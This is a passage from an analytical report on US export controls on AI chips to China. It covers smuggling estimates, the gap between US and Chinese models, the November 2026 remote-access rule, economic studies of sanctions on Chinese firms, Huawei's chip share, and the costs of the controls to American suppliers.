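The larger estimate, more than 1.5 gigawatts, comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Patel and colleagues first published it on 12 November in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (2026). It is based on the firm's own model of where AI chips are produced and where they go, and it excludes chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the controls. Outsiders can't easily check that model, but in December Nanos and colleagues supported it with public trade statistics.

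Taiwan records server exports by the country they are shipped to, while China records server imports by the country where they were made. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia therefore counts as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's figures and as an import from Taiwan in China's. The value of the servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China.

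That ratio is weak evidence by itself, because such mismatches are common and the same customs category includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China. Nanos and colleagues therefore divided the value of the shipments by the number of units. Servers from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, after a steep rise in 2026. That is about the price of a server with eight of Nvidia's best chips, and far more than an ordinary server costs. They conclude from the statistics that at least $11 billion of AI servers reached China in 2026.

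Other factors may explain part of this. Memory became much more expensive in 2026, which raised the price of every server. Some of the machines may contain AI chips that Chinese companies can buy lawfully. The average also depends on the unit count, which is often wrong in customs declarations. These factors could reduce the $11 billion, but they seem unlikely to explain an average of $400,000.

The trade data also cover only part of the 1.5 gigawatts. At $400,000 each, $11 billion would buy 27,500 servers. Each would draw about 16 kilowatts including cooling, so together they would need about 0.44 gigawatts, less than a third of the total. The rest of the estimate depends on earlier years and on the firm's private data. SemiAnalysis says it has consistently seen more chips leave the factories than data centres outside China report installing. Some of the missing chips could be in warehouses,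 or in data centres whose owners don't publicise them.

Epoch AI's own analysis of trade data, reported by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, estimated a much smaller amount, $3 billion of chips through Malaysia. The two amounts cover different routes and perhaps different periods, so they don't directly contradict each other.

Comparing gigawatts with H100-equivalents requires a conversion. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* estimates that 1.5 gigawatts could power as many as 1.5 million chips. That allows one kilowatt per chip, which leaves little for servers and cooling. At a more realistic 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the same power would run a million H100s. It would run 750,000 B200s, at about 2 kilowatts each, with the computing power of about 1.7 million H100s.

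The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and ChinaTalk have also published estimates.

| Estimate | Chips smuggled | Amount | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | In 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
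| Nanos and colleagues | Through late 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts, or roughly 1 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents | Not given |

These numbers are closer than they look. Epoch AI estimates that about 480,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled in 2025 alone. If smuggling continued at that rate, Epoch's cumulative total would reach about 1.1 million by the end of 2026, which is within the range implied by 1.5 gigawatts.

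But the agreement is weaker evidence than four separate estimates would be, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed some of CNAS's assumptions about the black market. Epoch AI also had to guess what share of smuggling is discovered, and considered values from 10% to 80%. One alleged case, involving a single Nvidia customer, accounts for about 111,000 of the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list. According to Grunewald, Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of that customer's chips. Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none of them reached China, but if Nvidia is right, the documented total is much smaller.

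Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. This shows that Chinese developers used chips they couldn't lawfully import, but they may have rented them abroad, which was still legal, rather than smuggled them.

### The gap between the best models

Chinese developers have perhaps a ninth of America's compute, but their models are not far behind. The fall in the American advantage from 9% to 2% that Abiri cited comes from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. That comparison ended in February 2025. *US vs China* cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the gap at 2.7 percentage points in March 2026, so it had stopped closing. *US vs China* contrasts that figure with a gap of 17.5 to 31.6 points in early 2023, but the older figures seem to come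 from exam-style tests, which use a different scale.

A difference of a few points on a leaderboard is hard to interpret, so Epoch AI measures how long ago an American model first matched the best Chinese model's current score. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, it found in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The gap it found in cybersecurity in October 2026 was close to that average.

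Other analysts give similar figures. AI Futures Project puts China three to six months behind. The China researcher Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that the best Chinese models lagged "by several months or more". He said American models led clearly in mathematics, coding and long autonomous tasks.

The gap has therefore stayed about the same size through four years of controls. Both sides in the chip sales debate cite this record.

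### What Chinese developers say

Chinese developers say that a shortage of compute limits their models. In December 2025, DeepSeek wrote in its technical report on V3.2 that the model's knowledge of the world was narrower because it was trained with less compute. At a conference in Beijing the next month, Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research on the next generation. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at no more than 20%. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, said at the same event that the gap might be widening.

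Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said in November 2026 that the new remote-access rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the next versions of Tencent's models (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). Lau was speaking to investors, whom a listed company has good reason not to mislead. But Tencent could also use a chip shortage to excuse a late model or to argue for more state support. His statements are therefore better evidence that a shortage exists than of how many months it delays models.

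### Serving the users

Benchmarks test a model on a few thousand questions, so they don't show whether its developer can run it for a hundred million people or for thousands of agents all day. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but argued that this parity would not reflect the bigger American advantage in total compute. The prediction slightly overestimated China's progress, but the argument about compute still holds.

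When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it said that a shortage of high-end chips limited its capacity to serve the larger version. Lin's complaint was about the effect of the same problem on research. Lost research takes time to show up in models, so the shortage may affect users before it affects the models themselves.

Demand has exceeded supply in the United States too, and Anthropic has limited usage by its heaviest users. Chinese companies have kept growing despite the shortage. Alibaba's revenue from AI, cloud and computing services rose 53% in a year to nearly 61 billion yuan ($9 billion) in the third quarter of 2026. It might have risen faster with more chips, but nobody has published a good estimate of how much faster.

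Open-weight models make the effect of the restrictions harder to measure. An American cloud company can download Moonshot's Kimi K3 and run it on chips that Moonshot can't buy. The controls therefore limit what Moonshot can serve from its own machines, but not how many people use its model.

Some Chinese developers have also changed their goals. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this partly to their constraints and partly to government policy. A company that can't afford the largest training run may work on cheaper models or industrial uses instead. Evaluators who compare only the best models would miss what the company lost and gained by switching.

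### No second China

To know what the controls have done, researchers would need to compare China with an otherwise identical country that could buy any chip it wanted, and no such country exists. A small gap therefore doesn't show that the controls failed, since China might have caught up completely without them.

Distillation also keeps the gap small, because it lets developers train their models on the outputs of stronger ones. How far they fall behind therefore depends on their access to those models as well as to chips. Parekh lists three American supports for Chinese AI: smuggled chips, rented chips and the outputs of American models. Anthropic treats stopping distillation and tightening chip controls as separate tasks. If distillation is the main reason the gap is small, the controls could be limiting access to chips as intended even though Chinese models remain close to American ones.

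Restrictions also take time to have an effect, because a developer can keep using the chips it has for years after a ban, and a model released today reflects experiments that began a year or more ago. The 2022 controls let Chinese companies buy the A800 and H800 for another year.

A lasting gap doesn't show that the controls work either, because American companies were ahead before October 2022 and have more money. According to *US vs China*, private investment in AI in 2025 was 23.1 times as large in the United States as in China. Kyle Chan blames Chinese developers' shortage of compute on limited capital as well as on export controls. Alibaba plans to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. As a rough comparison, France's Mistral can buy any chip Nvidia sells, and it isn't at the frontier either.

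AI Futures Project's figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the American advantage in compute comes from spending and how much from export controls. Public reports suggest that Chinese companies spent about 25% as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. If they also paid 60% more for the same compute, they got about 16% as much compute as American companies. Without the controls, the same budgets would have bought about 25% as much. On these figures, most of the American advantage comes from spending. But Chinese companies might have spent more if the best chips had been on sale, so the controls may also have caused part of the spending gap.

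A simple formula turns such ratios into time:

added delay in years = log(US advantage with the controls ÷ US advantage without them) / log(12)

The 12 is the factor by which effective compute grows each year if efficiency improves fourfold and chip supply triples, as in the earlier example about denial. The formula assumes that only compute matters and that nobody copies.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) has modelled much larger effects than AI Futures Project has. In its model, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China if there were no exports or smuggling, and 1.2 to 6.7 times as much if H200 sales were unrestricted. The higher figure in each range accounts for the speed of newer American chips on 4-bit numbers.

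| Comparison | US advantage without the measure | US advantage with it | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project: the controls' effect on prices in 2025 | 4 times | 6.4 times | 2 months |
| Rhodium Group: strict enforcement in 2027 | 6 times | 12 times | 3 months |
| IFP: total ban against free H200 sales, counting 4-bit speed | 6.7 times | 49 times | 10 months |
| IFP: the same, without 4-bit speed | 1.2 times | 21 times | 14 months |

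IFP's figures cover one year's production, so they exaggerate the effect on developers that already own older chips. Real developers also seem to lag less than the formula predicts. A fivefold chip advantage should give a lead of nearly eight months, but AI Futures Project expects only three to six. One reason it gives is that both countries divide their chips among several developers, so a single American developer may not have five times as many as its nearest Chinese competitor.

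An effect of two or three months would be almost impossible to see in the model gap, which has varied between four and 14 months for many reasons. An effect of ten months or more should be visible eventually, but the controls have never been as strict as IFP's total ban.

### The first weeks of the remote-access rule

The rule of 19 November 2026 is the biggest change in China's supply of compute in years, and suppliers reacted immediately. According to Stan, companies that sell Nvidia chips told cloud operators they would supply no chips if any of the capacity went to Chinese companies. That is much stricter than the rule, which still allows rentals below its threshold, and stricter than Nvidia's own earlier limit, which let operators rent up to half their chips to Chinese customers.

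Owners put thousands of B300 chips up for sale, many of which had been meant for data centres with Chinese customers, and Asian operators began seeking American buyers. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or operators had delayed or cancelled. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries and that banks paused related loans.

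These reactions show that Chinese companies are losing access to chips, but not yet how much compute they have lost. A delayed contract may go ahead once the operator has a licence. Shipments already on their way when the rule came out can arrive until 21 December. Chinese companies also tried to secure more foreign capacity shortly before the rule took effect, according to iNews24's *US to block China's use of AI chips abroad* (2026), which may have reduced the rule's initial effect.

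The rule could widen the gap in two ways, because Chinese companies would lose chips and American developers may rent some of them. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to respond by training models at home and serving them from abroad. That would make sense if they kept only modest amounts of foreign compute near their users, but their largest training runs would then depend on the chips in China.

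Commentators have already predicted the effect on models. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* notes that American developers are cracking down on copying at the same time. Parekh describes the American lead as growing from between three and six months to nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper end. The first useful evidence on these forecasts should arrive in the second half of 2027, because the models that Chinese companies release this winter will mostly come from compute they used before the rule.

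### A measurement that could settle it

The November rule could provide the comparison that has been missing, because Chinese developers don't all depend equally on foreign data centres. Researchers would need to know how much compute each developer used every month, at home and abroad, for research, training and serving users. They could then compare the developers that lost the most rented compute with those that lost little:

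effect of the rule = change in lag of heavy renters − change in lag of light renters

Suppose both groups were six months behind the American frontier in autumn 2026. If the heavy renters were ten months behind a year later and the light renters seven, the rule would have slowed the heavy renters by about three months more than the light renters. A crackdown on copying would have little effect on this comparison if it hurt both groups equally. The evaluators would have to use unpublished questions, so that developers couldn't train on them, and record how many users each company served and how quickly.

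There are only about a dozen serious Chinese developers, so one unusually good or bad model could distort the result. The compute figures are harder to get than the other data. The Bureau of Industry and Security will learn about some of the rented chips from licence applications and could publish totals without naming customers. For the chips inside China, researchers would need the developers' own records, and companies that use smuggled chips are unlikely to share theirs.

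## Do the restrictions strengthen the target's own industry?

Restrictions could slow Chinese AI developers for a few years and still leave China with a stronger chip industry. When Washington bans sales of Nvidia's best chips to China, Huawei gains customers who would have preferred Nvidia, and it can spend the revenue on improving its own products. Supporters of chip sales fear this outcome. But Washington also withholds the chipmaking machines and memory that Huawei and its suppliers need to fill those orders. Economists have measured both kinds of effect on Chinese companies, mostly outside AI.

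### When firms lose imported goods

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, studied a US rule from June 2007 that restricted exports to China of civilian goods with military uses. Officials had drafted a list of 77 product types, but dropped 18 after public comments and a review. Using data from 2000 to 2013, Liu and colleagues compared changes at Chinese firms that had imported any of the 59 controlled products before 2007 with changes at firms that had imported only the dropped ones. China's economy grew very fast in those years, and this comparison removes any growth that both groups shared.

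Affected firms' imports of the controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5%. Their imports of these goods from all countries fell by 55.4%, so other suppliers didn't fill the gap. The affected firms raised their research spending by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. They patented more in unrelated technologies as well as the controlled ones, so they were doing more than copying the missing parts. Their sales fell by only 3.4%.

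Chinese firms that made the controlled goods responded even more strongly. Their patent applications in the controlled technologies rose by 361%, but only from about one a year for every 50 firms to one for every 11. This result is also the least certain, because the tax records that show who supplied whom start in 2014, and Liu and colleagues had to assume that the same firms had been suppliers all along. A firm that developed a good replacement after 2007 was more likely to be a supplier in 2014, so the sample may overrepresent successful firms.

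In a stricter test, Liu and colleagues matched each affected firm with a very similar one. Research spending still rose, but by an amount that could be due to chance, while the increase in patents remained statistically significant. But a firm can file many patents without improving what it makes, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra effort led to lasting gains in technology or productivity.

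### When Washington names the firm itself

The Entity List, however, seems to have reduced patenting by the Chinese firms on it. In a World Bank working paper, *Technological Decoupling*, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) identified 182 listed firms among about 28,000 Chinese companies that patent regularly. They compared the listed firms with unlisted firms in the same sectors with similar patent records. Listing reduced a firm's patent applications by 9.9%, or by 14.0% after adjusting for how often other patents cited them.

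The whole decline came from firms that had worked with American inventors. Listed firms without American partners filed, if anything, more patents than before. Firms with the largest stocks of good patents also lost less. This suggests that listing hurts firms largely by cutting their people off from American colleagues, which would matter less to a company that already does most of its own research.

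*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) examines the finances of 149 firms that Washington listed under its export controls. The researchers work for MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. They found that listing cut revenue by 58%, assets by 36% and employment by 33%, compared with similar unlisted firms. The loss of revenue grew from 35% after one year to 82% after five, although the five-year figure covers only firms listed before 2020.

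Albertson and colleagues found no clear effect on solvency, a measure of whether a firm can pay its debts. But they included only listed firms with at least three years of accounts after listing, so their sample leaves out any that collapsed quickly. It also covers only about an eighth of the Chinese firms on the list, because most don't publish enough data.

They cite several other studies in which listing increased firms' patents or research intensity, which contradicts the World Bank result. Research intensity usually means research spending as a share of revenue, so it can rise while research spending falls, if revenue falls faster. Suppose a firm has revenue of $100 million and spends $10 million on research. If listing cuts its revenue to $42 million and its research spending by 40%, to $6 million, its research intensity rises from 10% to 14%.

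### Why these results can all be true

| Study | Restriction | Firms studied | Period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Controls on 59 types of goods | Importers of those goods, and their Chinese suppliers | 2000 to 2013 | More research and patents |
| Cao and colleagues | Entity List | 182 listed firms | Listings from 2013 to 2019 | Fewer and less-cited patents |
| Albertson and colleagues | Entity List | 149 listed firms | 2012 to 2024 | Much smaller firms, but still solvent |

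The 2007 rule cut firms off from certain goods but otherwise let them operate as before. Losing those goods gave them a reason to do more research, and because their sales fell by only 3.4%, they could still pay for it. A listed firm has the same reason, but it may lose half of its revenue and access to nearly all American technology. The goods covered by the 2007 rule were probably also much easier to replace than an advanced chipmaking machine.

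The studies also counted different kinds of patents. Liu and colleagues included utility models, a type of Chinese patent that covers minor inventions and gets little examination, while Cao and colleagues counted only full invention patents. This probably explains some of the difference in their results but not all of it, because Liu and colleagues also found an increase in the invention patents that Chinese examiners granted.

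A firm can also shrink and later become more capable. Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021, after it lost TSMC's chips and sold its Honor phone business, but it had recovered most of the loss by 2024. Albertson and colleagues found that listed firms' intangible assets, which include patents, partly recovered after four or five years, and they suspect new patents were the reason.

The two patent studies agree about suppliers. Cao and colleagues found that Chinese firms patented modestly more if they worked in fields that the listed firms' fields build on, and Liu and colleagues found that makers of the controlled goods became more inventive. For AI, the equivalent firms are Huawei, which sells replacements for Nvidia's chips, and the Chinese companies that make chipmaking tools. But Huawei, its chip manufacturer SMIC and several of the toolmakers are also on the Entity List, so they lose access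 to technology while gaining customers. None of the three studies can show which effect is larger for them.

### Chinese AI chips in 2026

Chinese chipmakers have gained customers. Nvidia supplied 34% of the AI chips sold for Chinese data centres in the first half of 2026 and Huawei 28%, according to figures from the market research firm IDC reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Jensen Huang told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95% of the market before the controls (*Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026)).

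凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) gives the shipments behind these shares. Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips, 44% fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, had 7% of the market, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. Nine of the 11 Chinese makers that IDC tracks shipped more than the year before. IDC doesn't say which Nvidia products it counted, or whether they include the B200s and B300s that nobody can lawfully send to China.

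These are shares of chips, not of computing power. *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026) roughly estimates that Huawei's Ascend 910C runs language models at 60% to 70% of the speed of an H100 and processes 4-bit numbers at about a seventh of the speed of a B300. That sevenfold gap is within the range of five to eight times that Feith gave the Senate.

If all of Huawei's 572,000 chips were 910Cs, they would equal roughly 340,000 to 400,000 H100s. That is close to the top of the range Feith cited for Huawei's production for all of 2026, but Huawei shipped these chips in six months. Either Huawei is making more than forecasters expected or many of the chips were weaker models, and IDC's figures don't show which.

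Chinese companies still prefer Nvidia for the hardest work, according to Li (2026) in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*. Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting very large numbers of them. Its next-generation chip, the Ascend 960, will go on sale in 2027 and will still trail Nvidia's best, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Huawei is also exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt.

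For now, Huawei's main problem is making enough chips. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that in September 2026 the company brought forward the training version of its Ascend 960 chip by nine months, but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand. A company that can already sell everything it makes gains few extra sales from a protected market, but it can charge more and has a better reason to build new factories. Its customers also write software for its chips, which may keep them loyal later.

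### Foreign parts and machines

Some of Huawei's success depended on foreign suppliers. The research firm TechInsights took apart several Ascend 910Cs in 2025 and found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei or its partners had evidently stockpiled these parts or obtained them through other companies.

Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped seven million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024, enough for 875,000 Ascend 910Cs at eight stacks each. Even if Huawei got all of them, they would last about nine months at its early 2026 rate of shipments. Huawei now has high-bandwidth memory of its own, according to The Straits Times. If it can get that memory in large quantities, the US memory controls will constrain it much less. Otherwise, its output of AI chips could stall even while demand grows.

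China also still buys most of its chipmaking machines abroad. Chinese toolmakers supplied 10% to 15% of the domestic market before the controls, but their share rose from 25% to 35% between 2024 and 2025, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. Their share is 40% in etching and in depositing thin films, two of the main steps in making a chip. CSIS thinks most of these gains were probably in tools for older kinds of chips.

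Lithography is much harder. CSIS cites reports that scientists in Shenzhen have built an extreme ultraviolet machine with the help of former ASML engineers and parts from older ASML machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the prototype had not yet produced working chips. ASML took many years to turn its first prototypes into machines that factories could rely on.

### The move to open-weight models

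Chinese AI developers may also have responded to the controls by releasing more of their work openly. In 2024, Alibaba published over 100 open-weight models in its Qwen 2.5 series, and Z.ai and Moonshot both became more open over time, according to Jin and colleagues. A developer short of chips has a good reason to do this, because other companies can then run its models on chips it can't buy.

Jin and colleagues looked for a response on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and can copy other people's projects to work on them. They counted these copies, called forks, in the weeks around four US policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022 and the export rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. Among developers they associated with China, forks of language-model projects rose by 143 a week per 1,000 projects, compared with 12 among developers they associated with the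 United States.

The difference is large, but the study doesn't show that the controls caused it. Jin and colleagues didn't know where the developers were, so they treated any fork up to hour 17 of the day as Chinese and any later one as American. If the hours are in universal time, as GitHub's public records are, the "Chinese" period runs from 8 a.m. to almost 2 a.m. in Beijing and also includes the whole working day in Europe and the morning in New York.

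The choice of events causes more problems. The CHIPS Act mainly subsidised factories in the United States, so it is odd evidence about export controls. It also came only two months before the October 2022 rule, so the five weeks after the Act overlap with the five weeks before the rule. DeepSeek released its V3 model 24 days after the December 2024 rule, so programmers may have copied language-model projects because of V3 rather than the rule. Forking a project also takes only a click, and many people who do it never use the code.

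Jin and colleagues also found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers published more papers on saving computing power, relative to American researchers, as one would expect if they were short of chips. But the comparison uses the number of papers, not their share of each country's AI research, so the rapid growth of Chinese AI research could account for some of the increase.

The chip controls probably strengthened the case for open models in China, but developers had plenty of other reasons to release them. China's government was promoting open-source software well before 2022, including in its five-year plan of 2021. Meta and France's Mistral released open-weight models without being subject to chip controls. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that openness helps a company attract talented people.

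### Beijing's policy came first

China's drive for self-reliance in chips also predates the controls. In 2014 and 2015, the government began a programme that CSIS estimates has since received about $150 billion of public money. It aimed for Chinese companies to supply 70% of the chips China uses by the end of 2025, but they reached about 30%.

Chinese research was becoming more independent too. Chen and Esposito (2026), in *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, matched scientific phrases in 6.4 million Chinese patents with earlier research papers. The share of these phrases that appeared in papers from China rose from 1% in 2000 to 26% in 2025, while the American share fell from 32% to 17%. China overtook the United States in 2021, the year before the first controls on AI chips. The same pattern holds for patents in semiconductors and AI. (A shared phrase doesn't prove that an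 inventor read a particular paper, and a country can be excellent at science without being able to build a lithography machine.)

CSIS nevertheless gives the controls much of the credit for China's recent progress. For years, Chinese companies resisted official pressure to buy Chinese chips and tools because the foreign ones were better. The controls gave these companies their own reason to switch, since they could now lose a foreign supplier at any time. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market fits this account. It was still no more than 15% after seven years of heavy state support, then reached 35% within about three years of the 2022 controls.

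That is suggestive, but in the same years the toolmakers also gained experience, and Beijing spent more and gave stricter orders. In 2024, for example, it reportedly told telecoms companies to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027.

Beijing's role is even clearer in AI chips. Nvidia could have sold far more H20s and H200s under American licences than it did. Chinese companies need official approval to import even the Nvidia chips that US rules allow, according to *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強* (劉, 2026). Much of the fall in Nvidia's shipments to China in the first half of 2026 was therefore Beijing's choice. But Beijing might not have made that choice if Washington hadn't already shown, with the H20, that it could cut off the supply.

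Huawei's phone chips are the strongest evidence that the controls helped China's own industry. TSMC made the chips until 2020, and Huawei had no commercial reason to leave. Then the United States cut off that supply, and Huawei took its designs to SMIC, which gained a demanding customer for its most advanced process. Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips* reports that more than 100 million products with Huawei's own Kirin chips have shipped since 2023. That would have been very unlikely without the American rule. The rule strengthened SMIC, but it also made Huawei's phones worse than they could have been, because Huawei still has to use an older manufacturing process than its foreign competitors.

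The controls probably sped up a programme that China would have pursued anyway. They seem to have helped Chinese toolmakers and chip designers find customers, and to have hurt the factories that need foreign machines. Nobody has measured how many years the controls added to the programme or cut from it.

### A test with chipmaking tools

Researchers could get a much better answer by applying the method of Liu and colleagues to chipmaking tools. The United States controls some kinds of tool but not similar ones. Chinese chipmakers publish many of their equipment tenders, so researchers could work out how much of each kind the chipmakers buy from Chinese suppliers.

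Suppose Chinese toolmakers' share rises from 5% to 25% for controlled tools and from 20% to 30% for similar uncontrolled ones. The controls would then have added about 10 percentage points. This estimate could be too low, because a chipmaker that fears new controls may switch to Chinese tools before the United States restricts the foreign ones. Officials also tend to control the tools that China finds hardest to make, so researchers would have to choose the comparison tools carefully.

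Market share alone wouldn't be enough to judge whether the restrictions have strengthened China's chip industry, since customers may buy a bad tool if they have no alternative. Researchers would also need to know how many good chips each factory makes, at what cost, and how many it could make without foreign machines or memory. Chinese companies keep most of this secret.

Even a large boost to Chinese industry could leave China with fewer chips for a long time. Suppose the controls block imports equal to 500,000 H100s every year, but cause Chinese factories to make an extra 100,000 in the first year, 200,000 in the second and so on. China would be worse off each year until the fifth, when the extra output would match the lost imports. It would not make up its total losses until the ninth year, and by then most of the early chips would be obsolete. If the extra output grew twice as fast, China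 would make up its losses in the fourth year. Researchers would need good estimates of both the lost imports and the extra output to say whether the controls have backfired, and they don't yet have either.

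## What the restrictions cost those who impose them

When the United States stops its companies from selling to Chinese ones, the American companies lose customers, and China may retaliate. The best-known estimate of the companies' loss is a $130 billion fall in their market value, from *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

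### Suppliers that lost a Chinese customer

Crosignani and colleagues started with 732 Chinese companies and institutions that the US government had put on the Entity List or one of two similar lists. Using a commercial database of business relationships, they matched 92 of these to their suppliers. They counted an American firm as affected if it had supplied a listed customer within a year of the listing. This gave them 156 affected publicly traded firms and 250 cases, because some firms had customers listed at different times.

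They then used each share's earlier movements to predict how it would have moved with the wider market around the announcement:

abnormal return = actual return − predicted return

In the 20 trading days after a listing, the suppliers' shares did 2.5% worse than predicted. The shortfall averaged $857 million in market value per supplier, or roughly $130 billion across all 156 suppliers.

Results varied so much between cases that the average loss could plausibly be anything from 1.2% to 3.8%, which would put the total between about $60 billion and $200 billion. That range is probably too narrow, because several suppliers often shared the same listed customer. In a quarter of the cases, the supplier's shares did at least 2.4% better than predicted.

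The suppliers' finances also worsened. Crosignani and colleagues compared them with American firms of similar size in the same industries that exported to China but had no listed customers. Over the next three years, the suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6% relative to those firms. Operating profit fell by about a quarter of its usual level, though this estimate is statistically weaker. Banks cut their term loans to the suppliers by almost half and charged them more to borrow. Spending on buildings and equipment didn't clearly change.

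The firms might have made up the loss by finding other buyers, but they didn't. Their total number of customers fell by about 13%. They gained no significant number of American customers, and buyers in Europe and allied Asian countries made up no larger a share than before. They also ended relationships with unlisted Chinese customers 50% to 75% more often, perhaps because they feared that those customers would resell the goods or be listed next. New Chinese customers became rarer too. (The paper puts that fall at 60% to 68%, but its own coefficients imply about 40%.)

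These listings took place between 2010 and 2022, and most of the suppliers made electronics or industrial machinery. The study is good evidence about what happens when an ordinary supplier loses a Chinese customer, but it doesn't measure the cost of the AI chip controls. *Collateral Damage*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, wrongly presents the $130 billion as the market's reaction to the chip rules of October 2022.

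### Why chip companies kept growing

CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, by Andreas Schumacher, found no substantial evidence that the controls harmed innovation at chip companies. Schumacher read what executives at the 30 companies in a leading index of semiconductor shares had told investors. He sorted the companies into those affected by the 2019 listing of Huawei, those affected by the October 2022 controls, and the rest. He compared their research spending and patent filings in the two years before and after each event.

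| Event | Measure | Affected companies | Unaffected companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei listing, 2019 | Research spending | about +30% | about +30% |
| Huawei listing, 2019 | Patent filings | +21% | +12% |
| Chip controls, 2022 | Research spending | +68% | +27% |

It was too early to count patents for 2022, because patent offices publish applications about 18 months after companies file them. Schumacher found no executives who blamed the controls for a decline in innovation.

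The controls almost certainly didn't cause the 68% increase, because the companies they affected sold AI chips and the equipment to make them just as demand for AI took off. Without the controls, research spending might have risen even more. Schumacher also included only companies that were in the index in September 2024, which left out any that had shrunk enough to drop out. His results are compatible with those of Crosignani and colleagues, who didn't measure research spending, because a company can lose sales and still maintain its research spending.

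Nvidia, the extreme case, reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, up 103% in a year, and net income of $65.3 billion. Its gross margin rose slightly over the same year, so it evidently didn't have to cut prices to replace its Chinese customers.

This was possible because chips were scarce. A company that can't meet all its orders can sell a chip meant for China to somebody else:

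lost sales = min(capacity, total demand) − min(capacity, demand outside China)

Suppose a company can make 100,000 chips a month, and customers want 80,000 outside China and 40,000 in China. A ban on selling to China costs it 20,000 sales a month. If demand outside China then grows to 130,000 while capacity grows to 120,000, the ban no longer costs it any sales.

Investors who react to an announcement have to guess how demand will develop. The semiconductor index fell 8% after the October 2022 controls and 3% after the October 2023 update, then recovered both times, according to CSIS. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the 2022 announcement, and hardly anyone selling chip shares that October could have allowed for what followed. (A recovery doesn't prove that the controls cost nothing, since the shares might have risen further without them.)

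Nvidia can still lose from the restrictions when chips are scarce. It had designed the H20 for China and couldn't easily sell it elsewhere, so it took a $4.5 billion charge when Washington began requiring export licences for the chip in April 2025. Companies also secure capacity based on the sales they expect. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the latest quarter, according to secwatch.observer, and might have risen further if it could have counted on Chinese orders. If the AI boom ends, Nvidia will want Chinese customers, who may by then have spent years writing software for Huawei's chips.

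### Who gains from the exclusion

Some of what Nvidia loses goes to its other customers. With fewer Chinese bidders, American cloud companies and AI developers can get chips sooner or more cheaply. The price of renting a B300 fell by about 7% in November 2026, around the time of the remote-access rule. Anthropic bought $5 billion of compute on short-term contracts in the third quarter, and a 7% discount on that would save it $350 million. Nobody knows how much of the drop the rule caused, or whether Anthropic's prices fell too. American developers also gain if their Chinese competitors' models get worse, but American companies that build products on those models lose.

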